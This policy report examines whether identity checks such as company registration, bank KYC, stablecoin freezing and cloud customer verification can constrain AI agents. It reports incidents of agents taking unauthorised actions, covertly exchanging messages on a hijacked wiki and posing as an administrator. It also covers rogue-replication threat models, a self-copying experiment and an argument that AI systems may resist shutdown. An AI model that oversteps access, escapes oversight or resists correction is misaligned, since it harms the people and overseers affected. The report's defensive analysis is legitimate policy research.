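For AI agents, that separate rulemaking matters more. FinCEN and the banking agencies proposed in June that issuers identify their customers much as banks do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Bank-Like Customer Identification Program Rules Proposed for Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) lists the same four pieces of data that banks collect, plus a date of formation for companies. Issuers would have to identify people who buy tokens from them, redeem tokens with them or leave tokens in their custody.

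Someone who receives stablecoins from another holder would not count as the issuer's customer, even though the issuer's program, a smart contract, records the transfer. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the agencies reasoned that such a transfer does not give the issuer the information it would need to verify anyone. They also feared that a duty covering every transfer worldwide could "cripple the industry". So an agent that receives stablecoins from paying customers or a developer would never have to deal with the issuer.

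The power to freeze tokens reaches much further. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) describes an April proposal from FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office. Issuers would need the technical ability to block, freeze and reject unlawful transactions, and to obey lawful orders to seize or destroy tokens, whoever holds them. Some issuers already have this ability. In August 2022, after the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service for obscuring the origin of crypto, Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC in addresses linked to the service.

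A stablecoin issuer can freeze a wallet without knowing who controls it, so freezing is one of the few penalties that could work against an agent without a principal, which can't be imprisoned but may well need money. Freezing raises the penalty in Surden's formula for deterrence above zero, although the penalty is limited to what the wallet holds. It also restricts what the agent can do next, because the agent can't use a frozen wallet to pay for anything else.

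Before an agent's stablecoins are frozen, someone has to notice the agent and persuade the issuer or a court to act. An agent that makes small, ordinary purchases may give nobody a reason to do so. The power to freeze has not stopped criminals from using stablecoins, which Chainalysis estimated made up 84 per cent of illicit crypto volume in 2025.

Nobody can freeze bitcoin in this way, but few of the sellers that agents deal with want it. Hodge found that USDC accounted for 99.6 per cent of the value paid through x402, so one company can freeze nearly all the money in this market. Ling and colleagues found that the largest facilitator handled 63.5 per cent of payments on Base. A regulator who wanted to check who pays whom could start there, though Cloudflare notes that sellers can also verify payments without a facilitator.

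### The claim that agents will use crypto because banks cannot serve them

In March 2026, Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's co-founder and chief executive, wrote on X that AI agents cannot open a bank account but can own a crypto wallet. He expected that agents would soon make more transactions than humans. Changpeng Zhao, founder of the exchange Binance, predicted that agents would make a million times as many payments as people and would use crypto to make them. Both men's fortunes depend heavily on crypto, but their argument should still be judged on its merits.

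The claim about bank accounts is true of an agent without a principal. Gong expects agents to first deal with one another at scale in decentralised finance (financial services that run on smart contracts). A software-controlled address can already use those services, while ordinary finance would require account opening, KYC and a decision about who is liable. Gong does not conclude that decentralised finance is safer or better.

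Most agents have a principal, however, and banks can serve the principal. Meow's customers pass one identity check and then let software run the account, and card networks issue tokens to agents whose owners they already know. Even on x402, according to Grigera Naón, a developer usually funds the wallet and the agent spends the money as it works. About 90 per cent of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days. The depositors are probably people or companies with bank accounts, and they can stop funding the wallets.

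These developers seem to choose crypto because it is cheap. Xu puts the typical card fee at 30 cents plus a percentage, which makes cards impractical for a one-cent purchase. Eric Jardine, the head of research at Chainalysis, told Grigera Naón that speed and low cost made blockchains suitable for trade between AI systems. Visa, which has an interest in the outcome, expects cards to handle purchases such as flights and stablecoins to handle tiny payments between programs. If card networks found a way to combine small payments cheaply, crypto would lose some of its advantage, but an unidentified agent still could not use a card.

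The predictions also rely on the number of payments, which is a poor measure of economic importance. In Ling and colleagues' study, the facilitators paid about a quarter of a cent in fees per payment. Agents could outnumber humans as payers while buying very little.

### What an agent can buy without cashing out

An agent needs an off-ramp only if it has to convert its stablecoins into ordinary money. If a seller accepts stablecoins, the agent can pay with them directly, and the seller can convert them at an exchange. The exchange will identify the seller and may ask where the money came from, but it has no relationship with the agent. Off-ramps are therefore a weaker barrier to agents than to human criminals, who usually want to buy houses and cars.

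An agent that can earn crypto also doesn't need an on-ramp. Xu imagines agents that pay for computing power and energy with income from their own services, with no human handling the money. Grigera Naón reports that agents already buy computing power, live web data, automated checks of software code, and answers from more capable AI models.

The market for such services is small so far. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 services listed in Coinbase's catalogue as accepting payment on Base, but most were near-duplicates, and together they had only 811 distinct payment recipients. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, with median earnings of $3.96, and 249 had earned at least $10. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, 474 still responded with a request for payment. An agent limited to these services could look things up and consult other models, but it would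 have few suppliers to choose from.

Some sellers are legally required to identify their buyers, and others need a name for practical reasons. An airline needs the passenger's details, and a landlord wants to be able to sue the tenant if necessary. From July 2027, the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will also require dealers in certain luxury goods, including jewellery worth more than €10,000 and cars worth more than €250,000, to identify their customers. A seller of weather data has no comparable duty. American businesses may not trade with people under sanctions, but no general rule requires them to ask every customer for a name.

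### How traceable the payments are

Anyone can read the whole history of a public blockchain and follow money from one address to the next, even years after the payment, but the blockchain doesn't record names. Bank records do, and outsiders normally need legal authority to see them.

Without special powers, Ling and colleagues traced the first deposits into the three wallets that had paid themselves 27 million times to two exchanges, Binance and Gate. Investigators with a court order could ask the exchanges who held the accounts that sent those deposits. The researchers also identified the operators of several large groups of wallets, because the operators had advertised the same addresses under their own web domains.

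Tracing depends on a wallet having been linked at some point to an identified firm or a public website. Most agents' wallets probably have been, since a developer usually funds them. Tracing is therefore good at finding a principal who does not want to be found. If an agent were funded entirely by crypto it had earned, an investigator would find its customers and suppliers but perhaps no owner. That could still be enough to identify which wallet to freeze or which hosting company to contact.

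Tracing cannot establish that a wallet's owner is an AI agent. Public registers let people declare that an address belongs to an agent, but Hodge notes that these declarations are voluntary and unverified, and that most participants do not make them. Ling and colleagues could not attribute payments from 457,400 wallets. They trained statistical models to identify those that behaved like artificial traffic, and the models flagged 88 per cent. The researchers treat this figure only as an estimate, because real agents also make small, identical payments at regular intervals.

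### Truth Terminal

The best-known AI system with a fortune in crypto is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand developer Andy Ayrey put on X in 2024. It posted about wanting money of its own, and in July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, an anonymous user created a memecoin called GOAT, based on a joke religion the bot had been promoting. The bot endorsed the coin, and admirers sent GOAT and other tokens to its wallet. GOAT's total market value passed $1 billion in November, and the bot's holdings were worth millions of dollars.

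Truth Terminal could attract money by posting, but Ayrey controlled the wallet. He has since worked on setting up a non-profit organisation to look after the chatbot's assets. Truth Terminal therefore had a well-known principal, which fits Xu's view that today's agents all depend on a human.

The wallet received a fortune without anyone having to prove their identity, and the senders could not check who held its key. If the software had held a copy of the key and Ayrey had lost interest, the wallet would have kept working, because a blockchain does not require confirmation that an owner still exists.

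## How well the checks hold together

A crypto wallet gives an agent without a principal somewhere to keep money, but the agent still has to find people who will sell it what it needs. Whether the other checks stop it depends on how often it can try to pass each one and on what else it can do if it fails.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose an applicant has a probability *p* of passing a check on any one try. If the tries are independent, the chance of passing at least once in *k* tries is:

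1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a check turns away 98 per cent of false applications, an applicant who tries 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The 98 per cent figure is only an illustration, because there seems to be no public measurement of how often AI agents pass real banks' checks.

A human fraudster can also try again but must spend time on each application, while software can fill in a hundred forms with almost no extra labour. Fees, delays and shared fraud records all reduce *k*. The table keeps *p* at 2 per cent, and all its numbers are illustrative.

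| What limits the agent | Tries | Chance of passing at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it stops after 100 tries | 100 | 87% |
| A $50 fee per try, with $1,000 to spend | 20 | 33% |
| A week's wait after each try, for ten weeks | 10 | 18% |
| Firms share records of rejected identities, and the agent has five identities | 5 | 10% |

A waiting period does little if the agent can apply to many firms at once. Records shared between firms work better, because they limit how many identities an agent can use rather than how many forms it can send. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that cloud companies already exchange information with other firms to detect fraud. However, shared records may also lead every firm to refuse someone whose identity a criminal has stolen.

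The nearest thing to a measured value of *p* comes from Findley and colleagues' first experiment with company providers, in which about one in 12 approaches produced an offer that required no identification. At that rate, 50 approaches would have about a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one such offer.

Real tries are seldom independent, however. Suppose an agent has a one-in-ten chance of producing an identity good enough to have any chance of fooling a bank, and banks accept an identity of that quality one time in five. The chance of passing a single check is still 2 per cent (0.1 × 0.2). But the chance of passing at least once in a hundred tries is only about 10 per cent, because nine times out of ten the identity isn't good enough and every try fails.

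Differences in what banks ask for make it more likely that an agent will be accepted somewhere. If 98 banks out of 100 would always refuse an application and two would always accept it, the average chance of acceptance is 2 per cent, but an agent that applied to all of them would certainly succeed. An agent may also learn from each refusal, which raises its chance of acceptance on later applications.

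The models that AISI tested in 2025 failed its simulated identity check completely, but this does not show that *p* is zero. Ten failures in a row are consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 26 per cent.

### Alternative routes

To pay for something, an agent might use a bank account, a crypto wallet or a person willing to pay on its behalf. If these routes work independently with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, the chance that at least one of them works is:

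1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)

The result can never be lower than the largest of the three probabilities, so the easiest route limits how strong the checks can be together. If, again only for illustration, the bank route works 2 per cent of the time, the willing human 20 per cent and the wallet 90 per cent, the result is at least 90 per cent.

| Situation | Chance that at least one route works |
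|---|---|
| As described | 92.2% |
| Banks become twice as strict | 92.1% |
| The wallet route works half as often | 56.9% |
| The seller refuses crypto | 21.6% |

Stricter checks at banks achieve almost nothing while an easier route stays open. Sellers have more influence because they choose which payment methods to accept and whether to ask for a name.

Many of the checks that an online shop faces rely on an earlier one, so passing several in a row is easier than it would be if they were independent. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of passing each of three checks would have a 0.1 per cent chance of passing all three if the checks were independent, but a 10 per cent chance if the second and third offices simply trusted the first.

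The next table compares the main checks. Its middle columns show how well each check establishes that there is a real person, that someone is responsible for what follows, and that this person intended the act.

| Check | Real person | Someone answers | Act intended | Delegated agent | Agent without a principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio company registration | Weak | Weak | Weak | Does most of the paperwork | Needs a signer and a statutory agent, but no named owner |
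| US tax number | Moderate | Moderate | No | Enters its principal's details | Has nobody to name truthfully |
| UK director check | Strong | Fairly strong | No | Principal verifies once | Has no identity to verify |
| US bank account | Fairly strong | Moderate | No | Principal passes once | Has no truthful answers to give |
| Bank monitoring | No | No | Indirect | May prompt questions | May go unnoticed if it spends in ordinary ways |
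| Ordinary electronic signature | No | Usually the agent's user | Weak | Can sign | Can click, but may bind nobody |
| Notarization | Strong | Moderate | Fairly strong | A human must appear | Must find a human to appear |
| Payment service for agents | Relies on an earlier check | Usually the customer | Within set limits | Can pay | Has nobody to enrol it |
| Self-custodied wallet | No | No | No | Can pay | Can pay |

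A willing human with a genuine passport would change most of the last column.

### What cloud providers ask for

An agent with no principal could operate without a company or a bank account, but it would still need a computer to run on. Most businesses that need a lot of computing power rent it from cloud providers, which run customers' software on machines in their own data centres.

Providers told the US Commerce Department in 2021 that they collected no uniform set of data from new customers. They normally asked for an email address and a payment method, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Heim and colleagues, who studied large and small providers in late 2023 and early 2024, give a longer list that includes names, phone numbers, tax identifiers, government-issued identity documents and the IP addresses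 customers connect from. They warn that customers could falsify much of this information.

A payment card is probably the most useful item on the list, because it leads back to a bank's identity check. Anecdotes suggest that some firms rent out powerful servers with almost no identity check.

### The 2024 proposal for customer identification

The US government has tried to make cloud providers verify their customers' identities, as banks must. Arnold & Porter (2024), a law firm, traces the attempt to a January 2021 order by President Trump that told the Commerce Department to require these checks for foreign customers. In October 2023, President Biden extended the plan to foreign firms that resell American cloud services and added a requirement to report foreigners who train large AI models.

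The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the department, published the proposed rule in January 2024. The bureau was concerned about foreign hackers who rented American servers for theft and espionage, then quickly moved to new ones. An attacker who can replace an account that easily has a large *k*.

The proposal would have required each provider to run a customer identification programme and make sure its foreign resellers did the same. The data collected would have included each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and phone number. Providers with good enough measures against abuse could have applied for an exemption. The department could also have restricted accounts for particular foreign customers, or for customers in countries with a record of abuse.

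Some commenters on the department's earlier plans expected identification to fail because skilled attackers would get past it. Others said restrictions would send customers to foreign competitors. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal had no "coherent and rational scope" and did not explain well enough what a compliant programme would require. It wanted the department to promote anti-abuse programmes that the industry had vetted before imposing any rule.

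*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Trump had revoked Biden's order two months earlier but not his own, and the department appears not to have finalised the rule since.

Even if the rule had taken effect, it might have done little about agents without a principal, because it covered foreign customers and software has no nationality. Providers would have needed a way to tell foreign customers from American ones, and the effect on AI agents would have depended on whether every customer had to prove their status or only tick a box.

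### The case for checks on large customers

Heim and colleagues want identity checks to focus on customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models. There are few such customers, so providers could investigate each one thoroughly, as banks do with high-risk clients. That might include commissioning an intelligence report on who really owns the customer. The Commerce Department's proposal covered only foreigners, but the researchers would extend record-keeping to large domestic customers.

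The amount of computing a customer rents is also harder to hide than the customer's name, because the provider bills for the number of chips and the time they are used. If the provider later learns that something is wrong, it can close the account. The researchers mention disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. They add that providers cannot yet single out a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

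The researchers accept that customers could divide their work among several providers, as money launderers split large payments to avoid a report to the authorities. Comparable records from all providers would make this easier to detect. Customers could also move to countries with weaker rules, so the researchers think the scheme needs international agreement.

This case concerns companies that train models. An agent needs far less computing power just to keep running. Heim and colleagues calculate that a developer would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days to reach the reporting threshold in Biden's order. Suppose a model's weights take up five terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 63 chips could hold one copy, and the model would need a few more to do useful work. A check that applied only at the training threshold would miss that copy and many others.

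Identity checks on large customers would miss a single copy of an agent, but a thousand copies would need more than 60,000 chips, and the agent would have to spread them over many accounts and providers to avoid attention. These checks therefore look more useful for limiting how far an agent can spread than for preventing it from running at all. To stop a single copy, providers would have to identify much smaller customers, which would burden students, researchers and small firms.

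The newest American rule on cloud computing also applies only to large amounts of computing power. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined speed. That is roughly 760 H100 chips.

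The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding existing chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries. But the rule also gives data centre operators a new reason to ask where a large customer's ultimate parent company is based, which could expose a company that nobody controls. This would be another unplanned control, though a narrow one, because the rule depends on where a company is headquartered and does not require a human being.

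### METR's threat model and its critics

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. The post found no decisive barrier to AI agents copying themselves and spreading outside human control. Few people had then seen an AI agent complete even a long office task unaided, so the conclusion was about what more capable agents might do.

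The general argument for this view resembles the calculation about alternative routes. An agent with some income would have to obtain chips, keep them running and avoid being found, none of which obviously requires superhuman ability. Chip sellers and owners are spread across many countries, so strict rules in one leave others open. An operation split into many small, separate parts could survive the loss of several, and governments have struggled to eliminate hacker networks and insurgent groups for much the same reason.

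"No decisive barrier" means only that no single obstacle blocks every route. An obstacle that leaves some routes open can still slow an agent down, cost it money and make it easier to notice.

Critics of the threat model focus on scale, arguing that an agent has to rent or buy more chips to run more copies, which makes it more visible and easier to shut down. Legitimate companies have far more computing power and can use their own AI systems for defence. Governments could also tighten control over new chips, so the agents' share of computing power would probably shrink over time. Both sides can accept that authorities might keep the total number of copies small even if they fail to find every one.

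Another objection is that survival alone does little harm. An agent that earns just enough to pay its rent is a nuisance, and AI systems inside the companies that build them may be more dangerous because they have access to powerful tools. Defenders of the threat model reply that an agent able to survive might also be able to improve itself or train a successor. They add that its existence could make it harder for governments to slow AI development if they ever wanted to.

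AISI's tests the following year gave each side some support, since the models failed at the identity check but not at renting machines.

### Assessments and incidents in 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether agents that AI companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running "without human knowledge or permission". Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies monitored them.

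METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The companies could withdraw from the exercise without public notice and could redact unpublished information. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims, but it stands by its conclusions.

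An agent inside an AI company already runs on the company's computers, so it doesn't need to open an account or pay for anything. Identity checks would matter only if it left and had to support itself.

Full escape by an AI agent has apparently not happened yet. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) treats it as hypothetical and distinguishes it from breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment, both of which AI agents have done. The paper's main example is an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

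*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) counts three major incidents in which agents left their test environments and took unauthorised actions. In one of them, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages about their tasks, and made some edits under an administrator's name. Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because it treats software like a person and obscures other important issues. The word also gives little indication of who is responsible for the damage. The agents in these incidents were run by an identifiable organisation, so a victim would know whom to pursue even though nobody there had intended the act.

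Public warnings have been more severe than the incidents themselves. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that rogue agents could take over the internet. METR's president was more restrained, telling senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

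Break-ins are a problem for any scheme that relies on identifying customers, because an agent that takes over someone else's computer never deals with a seller who would ask for a name or a payment card. Stricter checks at cloud providers might even make break-ins more attractive by comparison. Stopping the agent would then depend on computer security, and the machine's owner might be the first person able to notice it.

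## Which checks to keep, and in what form

An AI agent usually has to deal with a bank or a registry when it rents, buys or signs something, but not when it takes over someone else's computer. Governments are already rewriting the rules for renting, buying and signing, mostly to reduce paperwork or fight fraud. These changes will also determine which checks continue to restrain AI agents, whether or not governments consider that effect.

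### Four tests for a check

A check is worth keeping as a deliberate control on AI agents to the extent that it passes four tests:

1. **It ties an act to a person who answers for it.** If something goes wrong, a court or regulator has someone to pursue, and that person had some control over what happened.
2. **It still works when forgery is cheap.** AI models keep getting better at producing faces, voices and documents. They cannot so easily produce an entry in a government database or the secret key inside a national identity card.
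3. **It is hard to avoid.** If an agent can get the same thing from someone who skips the check, strictness elsewhere achieves little.
4. **Honest people can bear the burden.** That includes people with no passport, no free afternoon or no office nearby.

The first test matters most for delegated agents, and the third matters most for agents without a principal, because the threat of punishment does little to deter them. The ratings in the table are based on judgement rather than measurement.

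| Check | Someone answers | Survives cheap forgery | Hard to avoid | Bearable burden | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named human at registration | Yes, if verified | Yes, if compared with official records | Fairly, within one country | Yes | Keep, with a renewal date |
| Bank identification | Usually | Depends on the bank's methods | Less than it used to be | For most people | Keep, but rely less on images |
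| Off-ramp identification | Yes, for whoever cashes out | Depends on the exchange's methods | No | For most people | Keep, but not as a control on agents |
| Notarization of major acts | Yes | Fairly well, with electronic identity cards | Yes, where the act has no effect without it | If the acts are rare | Keep for a short list |
| Wet ink | Weakly | No | Seldom | Not for everyone | Retire |
| Checks on large users of computing power | Yes | Fairly well | At scale, but not for one copy | Yes | Introduce above a high threshold |

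### A named human at registration

Every company should have to name at least one natural person who controls it, and a public office should verify that person's identity. The United Kingdom now does this for directors. In the United States, the federal tax office asks for a responsible party but depends on honest answers, and Ohio may receive no information about a company's owners. The American check should be done by the federal tax office rather than the states. LoPucki expects states to compete by weakening their rules, and founders can choose which state to use, but there is only one federal tax office.

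The burden is small for each founder but large in total. If ten million people each took 20 minutes to prove their identity, the total would be more than three million hours, or about 1,900 years of full-time work. That is a reason to let people use one verification for several companies, as the UK does.

The verification should also expire, because an agent can keep a company running after its founder has lost interest or died. If the named person had to prove their identity again every three years, the registry would eventually notice if that person was gone. It could then send a warning before suspending the company, to give an owner who had just forgotten time to respond.

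Identity checks take time and privacy from honest founders, yet the register can still list the wrong person because people can rent out their names. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to find the true owner, but less serious if the aim is to make sure that at least one traceable human is involved.

### Bank identification

Banks should keep identifying their customers, because card payments, domain registrars and many cloud providers rely on that check. But they should rely less on photographs and selfies and more on electronic identity cards and independent records. They should also give agents their own credentials, and check again who controls a company when there are signs that this has changed.

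Making banks much stricter is harder to defend. As long as an agent can use a crypto wallet instead, extra requirements at the bank barely reduce its chance of being able to pay, and each one turns away some honest applicants. This doesn't justify removing the existing check. If banks stopped identifying customers, sellers who accept cards would lose the assurance that a bank has identified the cardholder.

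### Identification at off-ramps

Exchanges should keep identifying people who turn crypto into ordinary money, since this helps investigators trace fraud and laundering by humans. The check fails the third test as a control on agents, because an agent can spend stablecoins without cashing out.

Stricter checks could make agents harder to watch if they led more people to keep and trade their money in self-custodied wallets. Stablecoin issuers, which can freeze a wallet without knowing who owns it, are a better point of control for agents. So are the sellers of things an uncontrolled agent would need in quantity. The power to freeze money needs safeguards, including a quick appeal for honest owners whose wallets are frozen by mistake.

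### Notarization of major acts

Notarization suits acts that are rare, valuable and hard to reverse, such as transferring land or handing over control of a company. It is difficult to avoid when the act has no legal effect without it. The German video procedure is a good model because passing it requires more than a convincing face.

Someone an agent has paid to sign could still pass the check, while every honest house seller or founder bears the cost of the appointment. That is a good reason to keep the list of acts short, and a reason not to require notarization for every new company in a place like Ohio, where verifying one person's identity would achieve most of the same result.

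### Wet ink

Governments should drop the general requirement for handwritten signatures. A signature alone does not identify the signer, because the recipient rarely has a genuine one to compare it with. The requirement is also hardest on people who are disabled, live far away or lose pay for the time it takes.

Germany's rule on personal guarantees is the best argument for keeping ink signatures, because signing on paper makes people pause and a delegated agent cannot do it for them with a click. But a lawmaker can require the pause directly, for example with a waiting period followed by a second confirmation that the signer must give personally. This replacement should be in place before an office drops the ink requirement, because otherwise the office will also remove the pause, probably without noticing.

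### Checks on computing power

Cloud providers should have to identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. Few customers rent that much, so the burden on everyone else is small. Heim and colleagues describe four roles for providers: protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off those who break the rules. They argue that providers can often tell from billing and basic technical data whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing power the work has used.

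The main reason for doubt is that AI models may need data centres less and less. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines in a network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the break-in trivially easy, so the result shows that the model could copy and restart itself, not that it could defeat good security. The team expected models small enough to run on ordinary internet-connected devices to reach this level by the end of 2026.

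A cloud check would not affect such a model, but it would still limit agents that need the largest models or thousands of copies. That benefit shrinks as small models improve, so any threshold needs regular review.

### Three designs for identifying agents

The older checks identify customers, and a customer may run hundreds of agents. Several groups of researchers want to identify the agent as well.

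Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose "identity binding", in which someone authenticates a person or company, then links that identity to a particular running copy of an agent or to its actions. They compare this with number plates, which connect a car to a driver through a registry. An agent's phone calls, for instance, could carry a tag that leads to whoever controls the agent. The tag might show only that a real person is responsible, without naming them, or a trusted intermediary might hold the name until a court asks for it.

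Chan and colleagues want this link to be possible but not necessarily compulsory. They expect it to help people trust agents, since a customer who knows someone answers for an agent has a better chance of compensation. They also note that people can strip identifying data from a message and may be able to remove watermarks.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, go further. They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI system's act to a human, from "thick" identity, which separates one AI agent from another as a lasting unit with its own goals. Thick identity is difficult because agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. Their answer is the "A-corp", a company that AI systems run but identifiable humans must own. It would work as follows:

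1. The human owner registers the A-corp and gives its digital certificate to an AI manager.
2. The manager grants narrower powers to other agents. One might be able to read emails, and another to spend up to $100.
3. A public registry records the A-corp's keys and, if the A-corp wishes, the limits on each agent's authority.
4. A business that deals with an agent checks its credential against the registry, which should take a fraction of a second.
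5. If the credential does not cover the transaction, the transaction fails, much as a card payment above the limit does.

Thick identity would then emerge from self-interest. Agents need money and computing power, and the A-corp owns both, so its managers have a reason to share control only with agents that have similar goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly would waste their assets and fail. This prediction holds only if agents' goals are stable enough for other agents to judge, and Arbel and colleagues admit that this is uncertain.

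They do not expect businesses to adopt the system widely by choice. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, deceptive agents will lie, some buyers and sellers prefer secrecy, and others would rather not know. They would therefore eventually require agents to register and businesses to check them, with penalties that might include joint liability for businesses that fail to check. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance, health care and driving.

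Blycha and colleagues propose an architecture called AULA, in which each agent has an entry in a legal register that connects it to a responsible person or company. The entry also leads to documents that state the agent's authority in a form software can read. Before the agent acts, a separate program checks the proposed action against those documents and then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a human.

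| | Identity binding | A-corps | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system identifies | One running agent, or its actions | A company that AI systems run | Each agent and its authority |
| Who must check | Nobody, unless a law says so | Businesses that deal with agents | Organisations that have joined, at each significant act |
| Who answers | The linked person or company, perhaps with others | The A-corp, and its human owners if they could have prevented the harm | The registered person or company |
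| An unregistered agent | Can still deal with anyone willing | Businesses should refuse it | Members refuse it |

Identity binding and AULA both accept a company as the responsible party. If that company had no humans in it, like the ones Bayern describes, responsibility could not be traced past the company to a person. Both designs therefore depend on the check at company registration. A-corps avoid this problem by requiring human owners.

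None of the designs stops an agent from breaking into a computer, as Blycha and colleagues acknowledge. They add that AULA becomes more useful as people register a larger share of agents, so they want registration to start early. One company, Nooriam, developed the protocols that AULA uses and currently maintains them. A government that adopted AULA would have to consider its dependence on Nooriam, and the researchers suggest that an independent standards body could take over the protocols.

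Registration also doesn't show how well an agent works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that a credential establishes who is acting and with what authority, while evidence of reliability has to come from elsewhere. Mona, the agent that placed ten orders with one supplier in Stockholm, could have placed the same orders with a valid credential.

### What public bodies have proposed

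The US standards agency, NIST, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). In the same month its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in which Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an organisation should link agents to users, prove what an agent may do and keep logs that nobody can alter. The proposed project would begin with agents inside businesses and leave "external agents from untrusted sources" for later, so it does not yet cover agents without a principal.

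The paper received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). By November the centre had published a summary and was still collecting comments (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). In a post based on the responses, NIST says identity systems have had many of these problems for decades.

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. The bill would make large online platforms admit agents that users have authorised, through a separate entrance where the platform can tell they are software. Companies that supply agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the FTC could take them off the list for breaking the rules. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the list as a way to establish human ownership of agents.

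The bill is mainly about competition and consumer protection. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that it does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised. The bill would register suppliers, so a shop could not tell from a supplier's good standing alone which customer an agent was acting for.

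Estonia has moved faster. The Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* argues that a person should be able to let an agent view data, prepare a document or pay up to a limit without handing over all their rights. The more modest bill that resulted would link an "agent code" to a person in a shared register, and the minister in charge, Liina Vahtras, says the codes would not give agents identities of their own. The government narrowed the plan so that at first each individual could register one agent and companies could register none.

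Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of criticism. It said that a code alone would not make an agent secure, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). In the company's view, the agent would also need a means of authentication and signing as strong as a national identity card, or users might give broad powers to something less secure than their own login. Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026) reports that the cabinet still approved the bill on 12 November.

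Blycha and colleagues describe two other approaches. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of certain high-risk systems to register them in a database, but the requirement probably leaves out most agents and does not connect a system's later conduct to its entry. A draft law in Vietnam would extend electronic identity to software and let officials link the software to an owner or lawful manager.

Britain's data protection regulator has so far stressed existing law. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, quotes one of the regulator's directors saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". In October the regulator opened a six-week call for evidence to help it write a statutory code.

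### Liability instead of friction

Some critics would drop most of these checks and instead make people pay for the harm their agents cause. An identity check burdens everyone in advance, including the great majority whose agents do nothing wrong, and it may stop the wrong people. Liability falls on those responsible for the damage and lets each principal choose the cheapest effective precaution. Surden's criticism of latent constraints supports part of this view.

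For delegated agents, the critics are mostly right. Someone who knows they will pay for an agent's mistakes has a stronger reason to supervise it than a registration form gives them. But Kolt has pointed out that if a principal's liability depends on how much control they exercised, the law may reward people for not controlling their agents. He would divide liability among developers, suppliers and users according to who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it.

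Liability also requires someone to sue. Blycha and colleagues call an agent an "orphan" if the person or company that deployed it has died, dissolved, hidden or never existed. An earlier identity check may then be the only way to find out who was once responsible, though that person may have no money.

A bond could help with the second problem. Blycha and colleagues report a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for three levels of registration. The highest would require a surety bond, a guarantee that pays victims up to a set amount. The money would be available even if the owner had disappeared. Requiring bonds for every shopping agent would be excessive, but they could suit agents that trade with large sums or operate machinery near strangers.

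### The case for giving AI systems legal standing

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that denying AI systems any legal standing could be dangerous. If an AI system has goals that people dislike, people have a reason to switch it off or retrain it. If the system expects this, it has a reason to act against them first. Salib and Goldstein propose changing these incentives by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and bring claims for damage, so that both sides gain more from trade than from conflict.

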